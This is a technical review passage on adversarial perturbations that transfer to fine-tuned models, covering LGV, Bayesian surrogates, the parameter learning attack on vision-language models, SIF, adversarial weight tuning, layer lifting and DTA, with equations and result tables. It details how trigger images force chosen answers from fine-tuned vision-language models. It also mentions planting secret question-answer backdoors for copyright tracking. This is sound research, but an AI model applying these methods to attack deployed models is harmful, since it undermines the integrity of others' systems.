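Xia and colleagues designed $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ to imitate a change in weights, but it applies its random numbers to features. An attacker who holds the surrogate can imitate such a change directly by altering the surrogate's weights while computing the perturbation. One approach draws random weight changes and looks for a perturbation that works well on average across them. Another looks for weight changes that undo the perturbation, then improves the perturbation until it works despite them. Random changes clearly help against separately trained classifiers, but they have helped less, and less consistently, against fine-tuned models. In all three papers that tested both approaches on fine-tuned models, the second did better on average, though the margins varied widely.

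### Average-case and worst-case objectives

Let $\phi$ be the surrogate's weights, $\eta$ a simulated weight change, and $L(\delta,\phi+\eta)$ the loss that the perturbation $\delta$ causes in the altered model. If the attacker draws $\eta$ from some distribution $P$, the average-case objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim P}\big[L(\delta,\phi+\eta)\big]$$

The worst-case objective considers only the weight change that hurts the attack most:

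$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{\|\eta\|_2\le\rho}\;L(\delta,\phi+\eta)$$

Here $\rho$ limits the size of the weight change, much as $\epsilon$ limits the perturbation.

Suppose there are ten possible weight changes. One perturbation causes a loss of 10 under nine of them and 0 under the tenth, while another causes a loss of 6 under all ten. The first is better on average (9 against 6), but the second is better in the worst case (6 against 0).

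In principle, the worst-case objective guarantees that if the real weight change is no larger than $\rho$, the victim's loss is at least the value the attacker computed. But this holds only if the attacker solves the inner minimisation exactly, which isn't feasible for a deep network, and it covers only the loss the attacker chose, not the owner's unknown task loss. The objective is also pessimistic, because it assumes an $\eta$ chosen to defeat a particular $\delta$, whereas an owner fine-tunes without knowing about the perturbation. And if $\rho$ is large enough, some weight change makes the model ignore its input. Every perturbation then scores zero, so the attacker can't use the objective to compare them.

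For small changes, one can expand both objectives around the surrogate's weights. With independent Gaussian noise of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ on every weight, the first-order term averages to zero and a second-order term remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\delta,\phi+\eta)\big]\approx L(\delta,\phi)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2_\phi L(\delta,\phi)$$

The trace adds up the curvature of the loss along each weight. It is negative if the loss peaks at the surrogate's weights, so the average-case objective penalises perturbations that depend on having exactly those weights. The worst case already differs at first order, because the most damaging $\eta$ points straight down the gradient:

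$$\min_{\|\eta\|_2\le\rho}L(\delta,\phi+\eta)\approx L(\delta,\phi)-\rho\,\big\|\nabla_\phi L(\delta,\phi)\big\|_2$$

A random weight change of the same length has a much smaller effect, because in a space with many dimensions almost all of it is perpendicular to the gradient. With $p$ weights, its typical first-order effect is $\sqrt{p}$ times smaller, a factor of about 5,000 for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights, and about 84,000 for a model with 7 billion. Fine-tuning falls somewhere between these extremes, because it follows the gradient of the owner's task, so its direction is neither random nor chosen to weaken the perturbation.

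### How weight noise becomes gradient noise

Write $g(\phi)=\nabla_\delta L(\delta,\phi)$ for the gradient that the attacker follows. A small weight change alters it by approximately

$$g(\phi+\eta)\approx g(\phi)+M\eta,\qquad M=\frac{\partial g}{\partial\phi}$$

The matrix $M$ has one row per pixel value and one column per weight, and lists how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. If $\eta$ is Gaussian with covariance $\sigma^2 I$, then $g(\phi+\eta)$ is approximately Gaussian too:

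$$g(\phi+\eta)\sim\mathcal{N}\big(g(\phi),\;\sigma^2MM^\top\big)$$

*LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) uses this expansion to compare weight noise with white noise of covariance $s^2I$ added directly to the gradient. White noise has the same strength at every pixel and is independent across pixels. Weight noise is stronger at pixels whose gradients depend more on the weights, and it is correlated between pixels whose gradients depend on the same weights.

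For example, take a model with two pixel values and three weights that computes $c(ax_1+bx_2)$. Its gradient is $(ca, cb)$, and the two rows of $M$ are $(c,0,a)$ and $(0,c,b)$. With $a=2$, $b=1$ and $c=0.5$, the gradient is (1, 0.5) and the noise has covariance

$$\sigma^2\begin{pmatrix}4.25&2\\2&1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The correlation between the two pixels is 0.87, because a change in $c$ raises or lowers both gradients at once. The noise is also larger at the first pixel, where the gradient is larger.

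Each noisy gradient is roughly the gradient of a neighbouring model, so a step along it is a sensible attack on a network that somebody might have trained. Adding white noise to a gradient generally doesn't give the gradient of any such network. This may be why the structure of the noise matters, but the first-order formula can't be the whole explanation, since its noise averages to zero over many steps. Real weight noise also shifts the average gradient through second-order effects. Adding $M\eta$ to the gradient without changing the weights could separate the effect of the structure from that of the shift, but Gubri and colleagues did not run that comparison.

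The expansion also applies to real fine-tuning. If $\eta$ is the true weight change, $M\eta$ approximates the difference between the victim's gradient and the surrogate's for the same loss, including the effect of the changed activations, which Proposition 1 omits.

### Random weight noise and LGV

Gubri and colleagues first added white noise to the gradient at each step of the iterative attack. They tried standard deviations from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-2}$, and none improved transfer to any of eight ImageNet classifiers. They then added new noise to the weights at each step instead and computed an ordinary gradient on the altered network. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight raised the success rate on all eight classifiers by 1.1 to 20.8 percentage points.

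Only a narrow range of noise levels helped. Too little noise barely changes the gradient, and too much presumably ruins the network. Weight noise also required extra computation, because after every weight change Gubri and colleagues ran 10% of the training images through the network to recompute its batch-normalisation statistics (averages that some networks use to rescale their features). Without this step, the altered network might have failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its new weights.

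The full method, LGV ("large geometric vicinity"), replaces random noise with further training. It trains an already trained network for ten more passes over the training set at a high, constant learning rate, saving the weights four times per pass. The attack then uses a different one of the 40 saved networks at each step, so a step takes no more computation than usual. For three of the eight targets, the table gives the percentage of images that each attack made the target misclassify with a budget of 4.

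| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | Inception v3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 45.3 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| One network, with momentum | 53.0 | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| Ghost Networks | 63.9 | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Random weight noise | 60.6 | 22.7 | 6.6 |
| Average of the LGV weights | 84.9 | 42.4 | 12.2 |
| Average of the LGV weights, plus random noise | 90.2 | 47.4 | 13.5 |
| LGV | 95.4 | 67.8 | 25.3 |

A single network with the average of the saved weights achieved most of LGV's gain on the ResNet-50 target, reaching 84.9% without simulating any weight changes during the attack. Gubri and colleagues attribute this to the flatness of the loss around the averaged weights. Moving 100 units in random directions from the original weights raised the network's loss on clean images by 6.67, compared with only 0.40 from the averaged weights. The averaged network's perturbations also sat on broader peaks of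 the loss, so they are more likely to remain harmful if the target's loss is shifted slightly relative to the surrogate's.

The rest of the gain depended on the directions of the weight changes. Around the averaged network, random noise reached 90.2% and the directions found by training reached 95.4%. When Gubri and colleagues scaled the trained directions by half and added them to an independently trained ResNet-50, these directions still beat random ones by 10 points on average. This favours simulating weight changes by training instead of adding noise.

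However, none of the targets was fine-tuned from a surrogate. Every surrogate was a ResNet-50, and even the ResNet-50 target was trained separately on ImageNet. This matters for LGV in particular, because it moves the surrogate away from its original weights and lowers its accuracy by about five points. Moving away does no harm against a separately trained target, because the original weights had no special connection to that target. But a fine-tuned victim started from the public weights, and they may still be the best single guess at its current weights. LGV could therefore help less against fine-tuned victims than these numbers suggest, or even do worse than plain weight noise. It also needs training data for the surrogate's original task.

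### Whether LGV's finding conflicts with the gradient robust loss

$\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ adds noise without touching the weights, and Gubri and colleagues found that noise on gradients was useless. But they added that noise at the very end, after backpropagation had reached the pixels. In $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$, the noise multiplies differences between features, and backpropagation then carries it down through the lower layers. If there is one random number $\xi_i$ per module, the random part of the gradient is approximately

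$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\xi_i\,u\,J_i\cdots J_1$$

where $u$ is the gradient of the norm with respect to the noisy total. This noise has a structure of its own, since it can point only along combinations of $m-1$ directions set by the surrogate's Jacobians. The failure of white noise therefore doesn't count against it.

Changing a weight in module $i$ alters both $J_i$ and the activations that reach all later modules. The noise in $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ changes neither. It only reweights features that the unchanged surrogate has already computed, so the success of weight noise isn't evidence for $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$.

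A more relevant comparison is Ghost Networks, which randomly weakens or strengthens a network's shortcut connections, by up to 22% in these experiments. This applies multiplicative noise to features inside the network. It did slightly better than weight noise on all eight targets, so noise on features can help an attack as much as noise on weights, at least against separately trained classifiers. But unlike the noise in $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$, it changes what the later layers receive. Gubri and colleagues regard Ghost Networks as a poor substitute for sampling weights, because adding it to LGV lowered the success rate. That result is a reason to prefer LGV's trained directions to Ghost Networks, but not a reason to prefer random weight noise.

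None of the four attacks that Xia and colleagues combined with UMI-GRAT changes the surrogate's weights. Running MI-FGSM on SAM with noise added to its weights, and testing it on the same medical, shadow and camouflage victim models, would show whether $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ improves on the weight noise it replaces.

### Bayesian surrogates

The average-case objective needs a distribution of weight changes, and Gaussian noise is a crude choice. Two years before LGV, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, proposed a principled one. They assume that the attacker knows the target's architecture and training data but not its weights. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so from the attacker's point of view the final weights are a random variable. They argue that its distribution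 is approximately the Bayesian posterior $p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})$, which assigns a probability to each set of weights $\theta$ given the training data $\mathcal{D}$. The attack then minimises the average probability of the correct label $y$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})}\big[\hat p(y\mid x+\delta,\theta)\big]$$

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a deep network, so Gubri and colleagues sampled from it approximately. They added noise during training and periodically raised the learning rate so that training reached several solutions. On ImageNet, an attacker would need to train four or five separate networks to match the resulting transfer rate within the same architecture.

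Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, started by adding plain Gaussian noise to the surrogate's weights and improved the method in stages. Their surrogate was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and they measured the average success rate against six other architectures. The ordinary iterative attack succeeded 43.1% of the time, and weight noise raised that to 57.4%. Training the surrogate further to stay accurate under damaging weight changes raised it to 79.0%, and replacing the plain noise with a distribution estimated during training raised it to 83.4%. The best noise level without further training was 0.012, more than twice the 0.005 that Gubri and colleagues chose for their ResNet-50, so an attacker can't simply copy the setting from one network to another.

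These victims, too, were separately trained on the surrogate's dataset, which is the situation the posterior describes. A fine-tuned victim comes from a different distribution, in which the attacker knows the starting point but not the later training data or task. To apply the Bayesian argument, the attacker would need a prior over the tasks for which people fine-tune the model. The attacker could approximate this prior by fine-tuning the surrogate on a range of public datasets and attacking all the resulting models together. That would take far more compute than adding noise, but each sample would be a realistic weight change.

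### The parameter learning attack

The best evidence on fine-tuned victims comes from research on copyright. *Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that releases a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, and suspects that someone is selling a fine-tuned copy as original work. The company can question the suspect model but can't see its weights, so it computes a trigger image that makes its own model give an absurd answer, such as "ICLR Conference" to the question "Detecting copyright." If the suspect model gives the same answer, it probably descends from the company's.

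The company takes the attacker's role here, with its own model as the surrogate and the suspect model as the victim. The attack is harder than the one on SAM in one respect, because the victim must produce a particular sentence, or one with the same meaning, rather than just any wrong output.

Because the company wants a specific answer $\hat a$ to its question $\hat q$, it lowers a loss instead of raising one. The parameter learning attack (PLA) solves

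$$\min_{x'}\;\max_{\Theta'}\;\mathcal{L}\big(F_{\Theta'}(x',\hat q),\,\hat a\big)$$

where $x'$ is the trigger image, $F_{\Theta'}$ is the model with weights $\Theta'$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives $\hat a$ a higher probability. This is the worst-case objective with its signs reversed. At each iteration, PLA computes the loss and then updates both the weights and the image:

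$$\Theta'\leftarrow\Theta'+\beta\cdot\mathrm{clip}\big(\nabla_{\Theta'}\mathcal{L}\big),\qquad x'\leftarrow x'-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}\mathcal{L}\big)$$

The optimization adjusts the image to make the answer more likely while adjusting the weights to make it less likely. The altered weights are used only to optimize the image, so the published model doesn't change.

PLA keeps the weight change small through the learning rate $\beta$, gradient clipping and the number of iterations, rather than through an explicit limit $\rho$. With the settings of Wang and colleagues ($\beta$ of 0.0001, a clipping threshold of 0.005 and 1,000 iterations), no weight can move by more than 0.0005 in total. Their full fine-tuning could move a weight that far in about ten steps at its peak learning rate. Such small changes are probably enough for PLA because it selects their direction, as the factor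 of $\sqrt{p}$ would predict.

Wang and colleagues also tested a random noise attack, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights at each iteration. They argue that it should work less well because fine-tuning moves the weights by very different amounts for different tasks, so no single noise level fits them all, and because fine-tuning follows gradients instead of random directions.

They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a model with about 7 billion weights, on six datasets covering everyday photographs, text in images (two datasets), paintings, mathematics and molecular diagrams. They paired 200 images with each of five questions and measured how often the fine-tuned models gave the intended answer. For the backdoor in the table, which is an alternative to trigger images, the company trains secret question-and-answer pairs into the model before releasing it.

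| Fine-tuning | Ordinary attack | Backdoor | Random weight noise | PLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | 3% | 21% | 22% | 55% |
| Full | 2% | 11% | 16% | 52% |

Random noise gave inconsistent results across datasets. With LoRA, it reached 46% on one of the text datasets but only 2% on mathematics, where PLA reached 40%. Methods designed for transfer between separately trained models hardly helped. Under full fine-tuning, momentum raised the average from 2% to 4%, and randomly resizing the image raised it to 5%. PLA's triggers never worked on five unrelated vision-language models, so they must depend on something that LLaVA-1.5 shares with its fine-tuned versions but not with other models.

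Most of these victims differed from the SAM victims in which parts were fine-tuned. By default, Wang and colleagues froze LLaVA's image encoder and trained only the language model and the layers that connect the two. On the molecular dataset, they also trained the encoder, and PLA's match rate fell only from 58% to 53%. This result is encouraging for PLA, but it comes from one dataset with one question.

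If the learning rate $\beta$ is too low, the image fits the original weights too closely, as in the ordinary attack. If it is too high, the weights change so fast that the image never produces the answer. PLA also needs many steps and a fairly large perturbation. On the molecular dataset, its match rate was 10% after 300 steps and 58% after 1,000. With a perturbation budget of 8 instead of 16, the match rate was only 19%, and with a budget of 4 it was zero.

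Longer fine-tuning on the same data lowered the match rate slightly, but the rate roughly levelled off after four passes. Changing the number of training examples while keeping the number of steps constant also made little difference. Wang and colleagues tried to disable the triggers by pruning, which sets a model's smallest weights to zero. Pruning 10% of the weights in the attention layers and the MLP layers (the other main component of a transformer) cut the match rate from 53% to 38%, from 71% to 49%, and from 58% to 41% on three fully fine-tuned models.

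PLA may succeed partly because its objective doesn't require the altered model to keep behaving normally on clean images. The easiest way to raise the loss by changing the weights may be to make the target answer "ICLR Conference" less likely for every image, and fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers probably does the same. PLA would then be preparing the image for the same change that fine-tuning causes. To test this, one could leave the weights unchanged and penalise the words of the target answer by a fixed amount while optimising the image. If that worked about as well, simulating weight changes would matter less than the results suggest.

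### Later tests of PLA

Two groups have since compared PLA with their own methods. *SIF* (Zhao, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tested it on fully fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen2.5-VL. *Echoes of Ownership* (Xia, Ma and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$, used Qwen2-VL. All three papers include the same four fine-tuning datasets, which cover everyday photographs, text in images, paintings and mathematics. The table averages the match rates over those four under full fine-tuning.

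| Base model | Tested by | Ordinary attack | Random weight noise | PLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Wang and colleagues | 2% | 19% | 49% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Zhao and colleagues | 4% | 18% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Zhao and colleagues | 14% | 26% | 38% |
| Qwen2-VL | Xia, Ma and colleagues | 31% | 27% | 46% |

PLA was the best of the three every time, but its lead over the ordinary attack ranged from 15 to 47 points. On Qwen2-VL, random noise did slightly worse than no noise.

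The drop from 49% to 35% on LLaVA-1.5 may come from the choice of question. Zhao and colleagues illustrate PLA with a request to describe the image in detail. In the original experiments, "Describe the image" was the least successful of the five questions, averaging 31% on these four datasets. If Zhao and colleagues used similar questions throughout, their 35% is consistent with the original result.

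The two papers' results for the ordinary attack are harder to reconcile. Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen2-VL and reported match rates of 1% to 3% for this attack. On paintings, Xia, Ma and colleagues measured 48%, compared with Wang and colleagues' 2%. The PLA results are much closer, at 75% and 65%. The two papers must have run the ordinary attack differently, in a way that made it far stronger in one than in the other. Much of PLA's apparent advantage therefore depends on how strong the baseline attack is.

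Zhao and colleagues also found that PLA failed completely on a public version of LLaVA-1.5 that other developers had fine-tuned on LlavaMix, a collection of about 259,000 varied conversations about images. PLA, random noise and the ordinary attack all had a match rate of zero. On another public model, trained to turn diagrams into drawing code, PLA reached 13% and random noise 14%. Wang and colleagues had concluded that more fine-tuning would not disable their triggers, but they had varied only how long they trained on narrow datasets. Broad retraining on how to answer questions seems much more destructive. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it removes the shortcuts PLA uses to force an answer unrelated to the image.

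Quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory, changes them without regard to any task. With LLaVA-1.5's weights rounded to 4 bits, the ordinary attack still matched 31% of the time and PLA 40%. The ordinary attack thus survives rounding far better than fine-tuning, and PLA improves on it less. In pruning tests, Wang and colleagues had found the attention layers the most sensitive. But when Zhao and colleagues pruned 20% of the weights in LLaVA-1.5, PLA still matched 90% of the time after they pruned the attention layers and only 24% after they pruned the MLP layers. The two papers pruned different amounts, and Wang and colleagues pruned models that they had already fine-tuned.

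### Worst-case changes to activations

SIF, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, applies the worst-case idea to activations instead of weights. At each iteration, it computes the gradient $g_\ell$ of its loss with respect to the activations $h_\ell$ of every layer. It then pushes all the activations in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\tilde h_\ell=h_\ell+\rho\,\frac{g_\ell}{\sqrt{\sum_j\|g_j\|_2^2}}$$

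The division sets the total length of the push to $\rho$. SIF runs the model again with these altered activations and optimizes the image under them. Of the methods here, it is the closest to a worst-case version of $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$, since both work on features and leave the weights alone. But SIF chooses the direction of the change, and the altered features pass through the later layers.

The gain from this step was modest:

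| Change to LLaVA-1.5 | PLA | SIF without the worst-case step | SIF with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-bit rounding | 40% | 46% | 49% |
| LlavaMix | 0% | 26% | 31% |
| Diagrams to code | 13% | 28% | 37% |
| Mathematics | 37% | 42% | 49% |

SIF beat PLA even without simulating any change to the model, apparently because its goal is less demanding. Its images lead the model to describe the picture normally while favouring words from a secret list, and a statistical test detects the excess, whereas PLA's images have to force an absurd sentence. The match rates therefore measure different things. Still, changing the goal alone raised the rate on LlavaMix from zero to 26%, and the worst-case step added only five points. A perturbation's survival under fine-tuning may depend more on the behaviour it is meant to produce than on how the attacker simulates the fine-tuning.

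Xia, Ma and colleagues kept PLA's opposing weight updates and added a second goal of pulling the image's features towards those of the target text. Under full fine-tuning of Qwen2-VL, this addition raised the average match rate over five datasets from 49% to 54%.

### Adversarial weight tuning

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, a paper published at the AAAI conference in 2025, changed the surrogate's weights to attack separately trained classifiers. They begin with the average-case objective, treating other models of the same architecture as the surrogate plus a random weight change. Their algorithm, however, is closer to the worst case. Before each step of the attack, it adjusts the surrogate's weights $\theta$ to solve

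$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\eta\|_2\le\rho}\;\big[\ell(x'_t,y;\theta+\eta)+\ell(x,y;\theta+\eta)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss, $x$ the clean image, $x'_t$ the perturbed image so far, and $y$ the correct label.

Adversarial weight tuning opposes the perturbation, as PLA does. The attack raises $\ell$ on the perturbed image, while the outer weight update lowers it. The inner maximisation also raises $\ell$, but only to find a nearby point where the loss is high, and the algorithm keeps only the outer update. Unlike in PLA, the second term also lowers the loss on the clean image, so the surrogate remains a working classifier. Adversarial weight tuning needs no data beyond the image under attack, which is an advantage over LGV.

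With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a vision transformer as the victim, weight tuning succeeded 59.0% of the time, compared with 49.2% for PGN and 11.7% for MI-FGSM. Against Inception v4, weight tuning succeeded 77.0% of the time and PGN 73.2%. The full method also averages gradients over sampled images much as PGN does, so the margin over PGN roughly measures what the tuning adds. Chen and colleagues isolated this effect more cleanly by adding only the tuning to existing attacks. Success against Inception v4 rose from 43.3% to 48.5% for an attack that randomly resizes the image, and from 39.3% to 58.2% for one that averages gradients over copies of different brightness.

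Chen and colleagues also measured how much each attack's images changed the surrogate's output when they added random noise to its weights. If transfer depended on withstanding random weight changes, attacks with smaller output changes should transfer better. Weight tuning did have the smallest change, but at two noise levels MI-FGSM's images were more stable than PGN's, even though PGN transferred far better. They attribute this to using only ten noise samples per image. The measure also ignores harm, so a perturbation that barely affects the model can be stable but useless to an attacker.

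### PLA and the gradient robust loss

No direct comparison of PLA with $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ appears to have been published, and their separate results don't show which withstands fine-tuning better. PLA takes 1,000 steps with a perturbation budget of 16 to make a model output a chosen sentence. Xia and colleagues used ten steps and a budget of 10, and needed only to damage SAM's masks. PLA also needs far more computation per step because it computes gradients for billions of weights.

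To compare them on SAM, one could use feature distance as the loss in the worst-case objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\min_{\|\eta\|_2\le\rho}\;\big\|E_{\phi+\eta}(x+\delta)-E_{\phi+\eta}(x)\big\|$$

Here $E_{\phi+\eta}$ is SAM's encoder with altered weights. Copying PLA's weight updates unchanged would probably work badly, because they could reduce this distance by shrinking all the features, which no owner would do when fine-tuning. The objective would need a term that keeps the clean image's features close to their original values, like the clean-image term in adversarial weight tuning. The frozen-encoder version of the medical model would again be a useful control. If opposing weight updates work by preparing the perturbation for fine-tuning, they should give no advantage there.

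## Attacking features that fine-tuning leaves in place

$\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ and the parameter learning attack both try to imitate the weight change. An attacker could instead ignore it and damage features that the victim still shares with the surrogate. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the first $k$ layers alone. A perturbation then changes the output of layer $k$ by the same amount $d^k$ in both models, and the attacker can measure $d^k$ exactly on the surrogate. If $T_v$ stands for the victim's remaining layers, the victim's output changes by

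$$T_v(y^k+d^k)-T_v(y^k)$$

and only $T_v$ is unknown.

This attack works only if fine-tuning changes some part of the network very little, damage there reaches the output, and the attacker can find that part without access to the fine-tuned model. The first two requirements trade off against each other, because a shallow layer has fewer changed weights beneath it but more changed layers above it that might undo the damage.

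### Low-level layer lifting

Low-level layer lifting, an attack from 2022, bets on the shallow layers. It learns a single perturbation for all images by making the output of an early layer as large as possible, averaged over the pre-training images $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\|f^k(x+\delta)\|_F^2\big]$$

Here $f^k(x+\delta)$ is the output of layer $k$, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of its entries. Unlike feature distance, this loss doesn't involve the clean image. It uses shallow layers because fine-tuning changes their weights less than those of later layers. Shallow layers mostly respond to edges and textures, which almost any visual task needs.

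The basic version lifts one layer. A second version lifts two, and a third also trains the perturbation on random noise images so it depends less on the pre-training data. The table gives the victims' average error over ten classification datasets after ordinary fine-tuning. The attack's "success rate" is this error, so it includes images the victim would misclassify even without the perturbation.

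| Pre-trained model | No attack | Best earlier universal attack | One layer | Two layers | With noise images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | 12.7% | 59.3% | 66.9% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 69.3% | 71.2% | 72.6% | 77.8% |
| Vision transformer (MAE) | 12.3% | 77.7% | 94.0% | 94.4% | 95.3% |

Harm to the surrogate's own task poorly predicted harm downstream. On ResNet-50, a classic universal attack gave an error of 95.3% on ImageNet but only 55.2% on the downstream datasets, while lifting the activations of one layer gave 45.5% on ImageNet and 71.2% downstream. Adding the network's three deeper blocks to the loss weakened the attack. The downstream error fell by about one point when they had a small weight, and from 72.6% to 62.4% when the weight was 100.

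A second argument for attacking shallow layers is unrelated to fine-tuning. Their gradients are more similar from one image to the next, which makes it easier to learn one perturbation for all images. On ResNet-50, the average cosine similarity between gradients was 0.55 for lifting and at most 0.04 for five other attacks. But the attack with the lowest similarity, 0.001, had the second-highest downstream error, so gradient similarity can't explain much of the transfer.

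The attack did far worse when the owner fine-tuned ResNet-50 on perturbed images (adversarial fine-tuning). The two-layer version then produced an error rate of 30.8%, compared with 30.0% for the best rival attack. One weak rival produced only 22.0%, so the victims' error on clean images was probably no higher than that, and lifting still added about nine points. Adversarial pre-training followed by ordinary fine-tuning gave little protection, with error rates of up to 68.9%. The fine-tuning method therefore matters a great deal, even for an attack on layers that fine-tuning supposedly leaves in place.

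### Texture as a lasting weakness

A weakness could also persist without any layer staying fixed. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, start from the observation that image models rely heavily on texture, which sits in an image's high frequencies. Their attack, AdvEncoder, trains a generator network to produce one perturbation for all images, using the loss

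$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{adv}-5\,\|\mathcal{H}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{H}(x)\|_2+\|\delta\|_2$$

The generator minimises this objective. $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ falls as the encoder's features for the perturbed image move away from those for the clean one. $\mathcal{H}$ is a filter that keeps only high frequencies, and the last term keeps the perturbation small.

If the filter is linear, as such filters usually are, $\mathcal{H}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{H}(x)$ equals $\mathcal{H}(\delta)$. The middle term then depends on neither the image nor the encoder, and only rewards high-frequency noise. Fine-tuning cannot change this term, but whether the noise harms a victim depends on how much the victim still relies on texture.

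Zhou and colleagues compared AdvEncoder with low-level layer lifting on six ImageNet encoders, with STL10 (a set of photographs in ten classes) as the downstream dataset. AdvEncoder succeeded 56% of the time on average, compared with 42% for the best version of lifting and about 49% for two older universal attacks. Lifting may have done worse because it was designed to use the pre-training data, and the attacker had only CIFAR-10 images. The comparison is also weak evidence about fine-tuning, because the victim models apparently kept the public encoder unchanged. In a separate test, they fully fine-tuned one encoder and found that AdvEncoder still worked well.

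### Choosing the layer on the surrogate

Lifting fixes the layer in advance. Downstream Transfer Attack (DTA), the method of Zheng and colleagues, chooses it separately for each image. A vision transformer represents an image as a set of tokens, one vector per patch plus usually a summary vector. DTA measures damage at layer $k$ by average token cosine similarity:

$$\mathcal{L}^k(x,x')=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\cos\big(f^k(x)_t,\;f^k(x')_t\big)$$

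where $x'$ is the perturbed image and $T$ the set of tokens. The attack lowers this number. (The printed update rule adds the gradient's sign, which would raise it, so the code presumably subtracts.)

Averaging the cosines of individual tokens is different from joining all tokens into one long vector and taking a single cosine. If the attack leaves a token of length 10 unchanged and reverses a token of length 1, the single cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, because the longer token dominates. The token average is 0 because both tokens count equally. Zheng and colleagues justify averaging by saying that vectors with 151,296 entries are difficult to compare, but the equal weighting may matter as much.

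The measure also ignores the length of the vectors, whereas lifting only makes the vectors longer. In an ablation, Zheng and colleagues found that lengthening the features worked poorly when the attacker could tailor the perturbation to each image.

To choose the layers, DTA first attacks layer 1 with three large steps. If the similarity there drops below 0.25, it stops. Otherwise it restarts from new random noise and attacks all layers from one third of the way up to the last, which are layers 4 to 12 in a 12-layer model. It then attacks only the four layers with the lowest similarity in a final run of 20 steps. One joint attack is enough to rank the layers because it gives nearly the same order as attacking each one separately.

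Zheng and colleagues tested transformers pre-trained in three ways. MAE hides parts of an image and trains the model to reconstruct them. DINO trains the model, without labels, to represent different views of an image alike. AugReg is ordinary training with labels. The researchers fine-tuned each model on ten datasets in three ways and attacked with a budget of 10. NRDM, an older attack, maximises feature distance at a fixed layer, here layer 8. The table gives the error of the fine-tuned models, and its first row averages the clean accuracies they report.

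| Attack | AugReg, full fine-tuning | DINO, full | MAE, full | All, full | All, LoRA | All, adapters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.4% | 11.7% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 16.1% |
| Low-level layer lifting | 34.4% | 23.0% | 94.7% | 50.7% | 63.2% | 66.5% |
| NRDM | 93.6% | 82.5% | 71.4% | 82.5% | 85.8% | 92.5% |
| DTA | 96.4% | 88.1% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |

Lifting matched DTA on MAE models but barely worked on DINO models, where it added only 11 points to the clean error. NRDM was weakest on MAE. The pattern is explained by where the attack could push similarity lowest, which was in layers 1 to 3 for MAE, 7 to 9 for DINO, and 11 and 12 for AugReg, so no fixed depth suits all three. Lifting first succeeded on a vision transformer with an MAE model, the only kind here that suits it.

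These results also count against the idea that an attacker must avoid layers that fine-tuning changes. DTA ranks layers by how easily the attacker can disturb them in the surrogate, not by how much fine-tuning will change them. One would expect fine-tuning to change the last layers of AugReg models most, yet DTA often succeeded on these models after full fine-tuning. The change may still matter, because when Zheng and colleagues attacked single layers of AugReg models, attacks on middle layers succeeded most often, even though similarity fell lowest in the deepest layers. How easily an attacker can disturb a layer in the surrogate is therefore a good but imperfect guide to transfer.

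Larger models were harder to attack. On four datasets, DTA's success rate against fully fine-tuned AugReg models fell from 93% for the small transformer to 75% for the large one.

### LoRA, full fine-tuning and the shallow layers

Zheng and colleagues attribute the greater vulnerability of LoRA and adapter models to their original weights staying fixed. Clean error can't explain the LoRA result, since it averages 14.2% for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. But for DTA the gap is small and uneven. LoRA raised DTA's average success rate by 2.1 points, and almost 90% of that increase came from two of the thirty models, the DINO models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). AugReg models were slightly more vulnerable after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. The difference was clearer for encoders with adversarial pre-training, where the success rate was almost 10 points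 higher against LoRA at similar clean accuracy.

The gap was largest for low-level layer lifting, at 12.5 points, against 3.3 for NRDM. This is awkward for the argument behind lifting. If full fine-tuning hardly changed the shallow layers, an attack on those layers should have been the least sensitive to the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Either the shallow layers change more than the argument assumes, or full fine-tuning teaches the later layers to ignore the damage. (DTA had less room to gain because it was already above 93%, but NRDM was not.)

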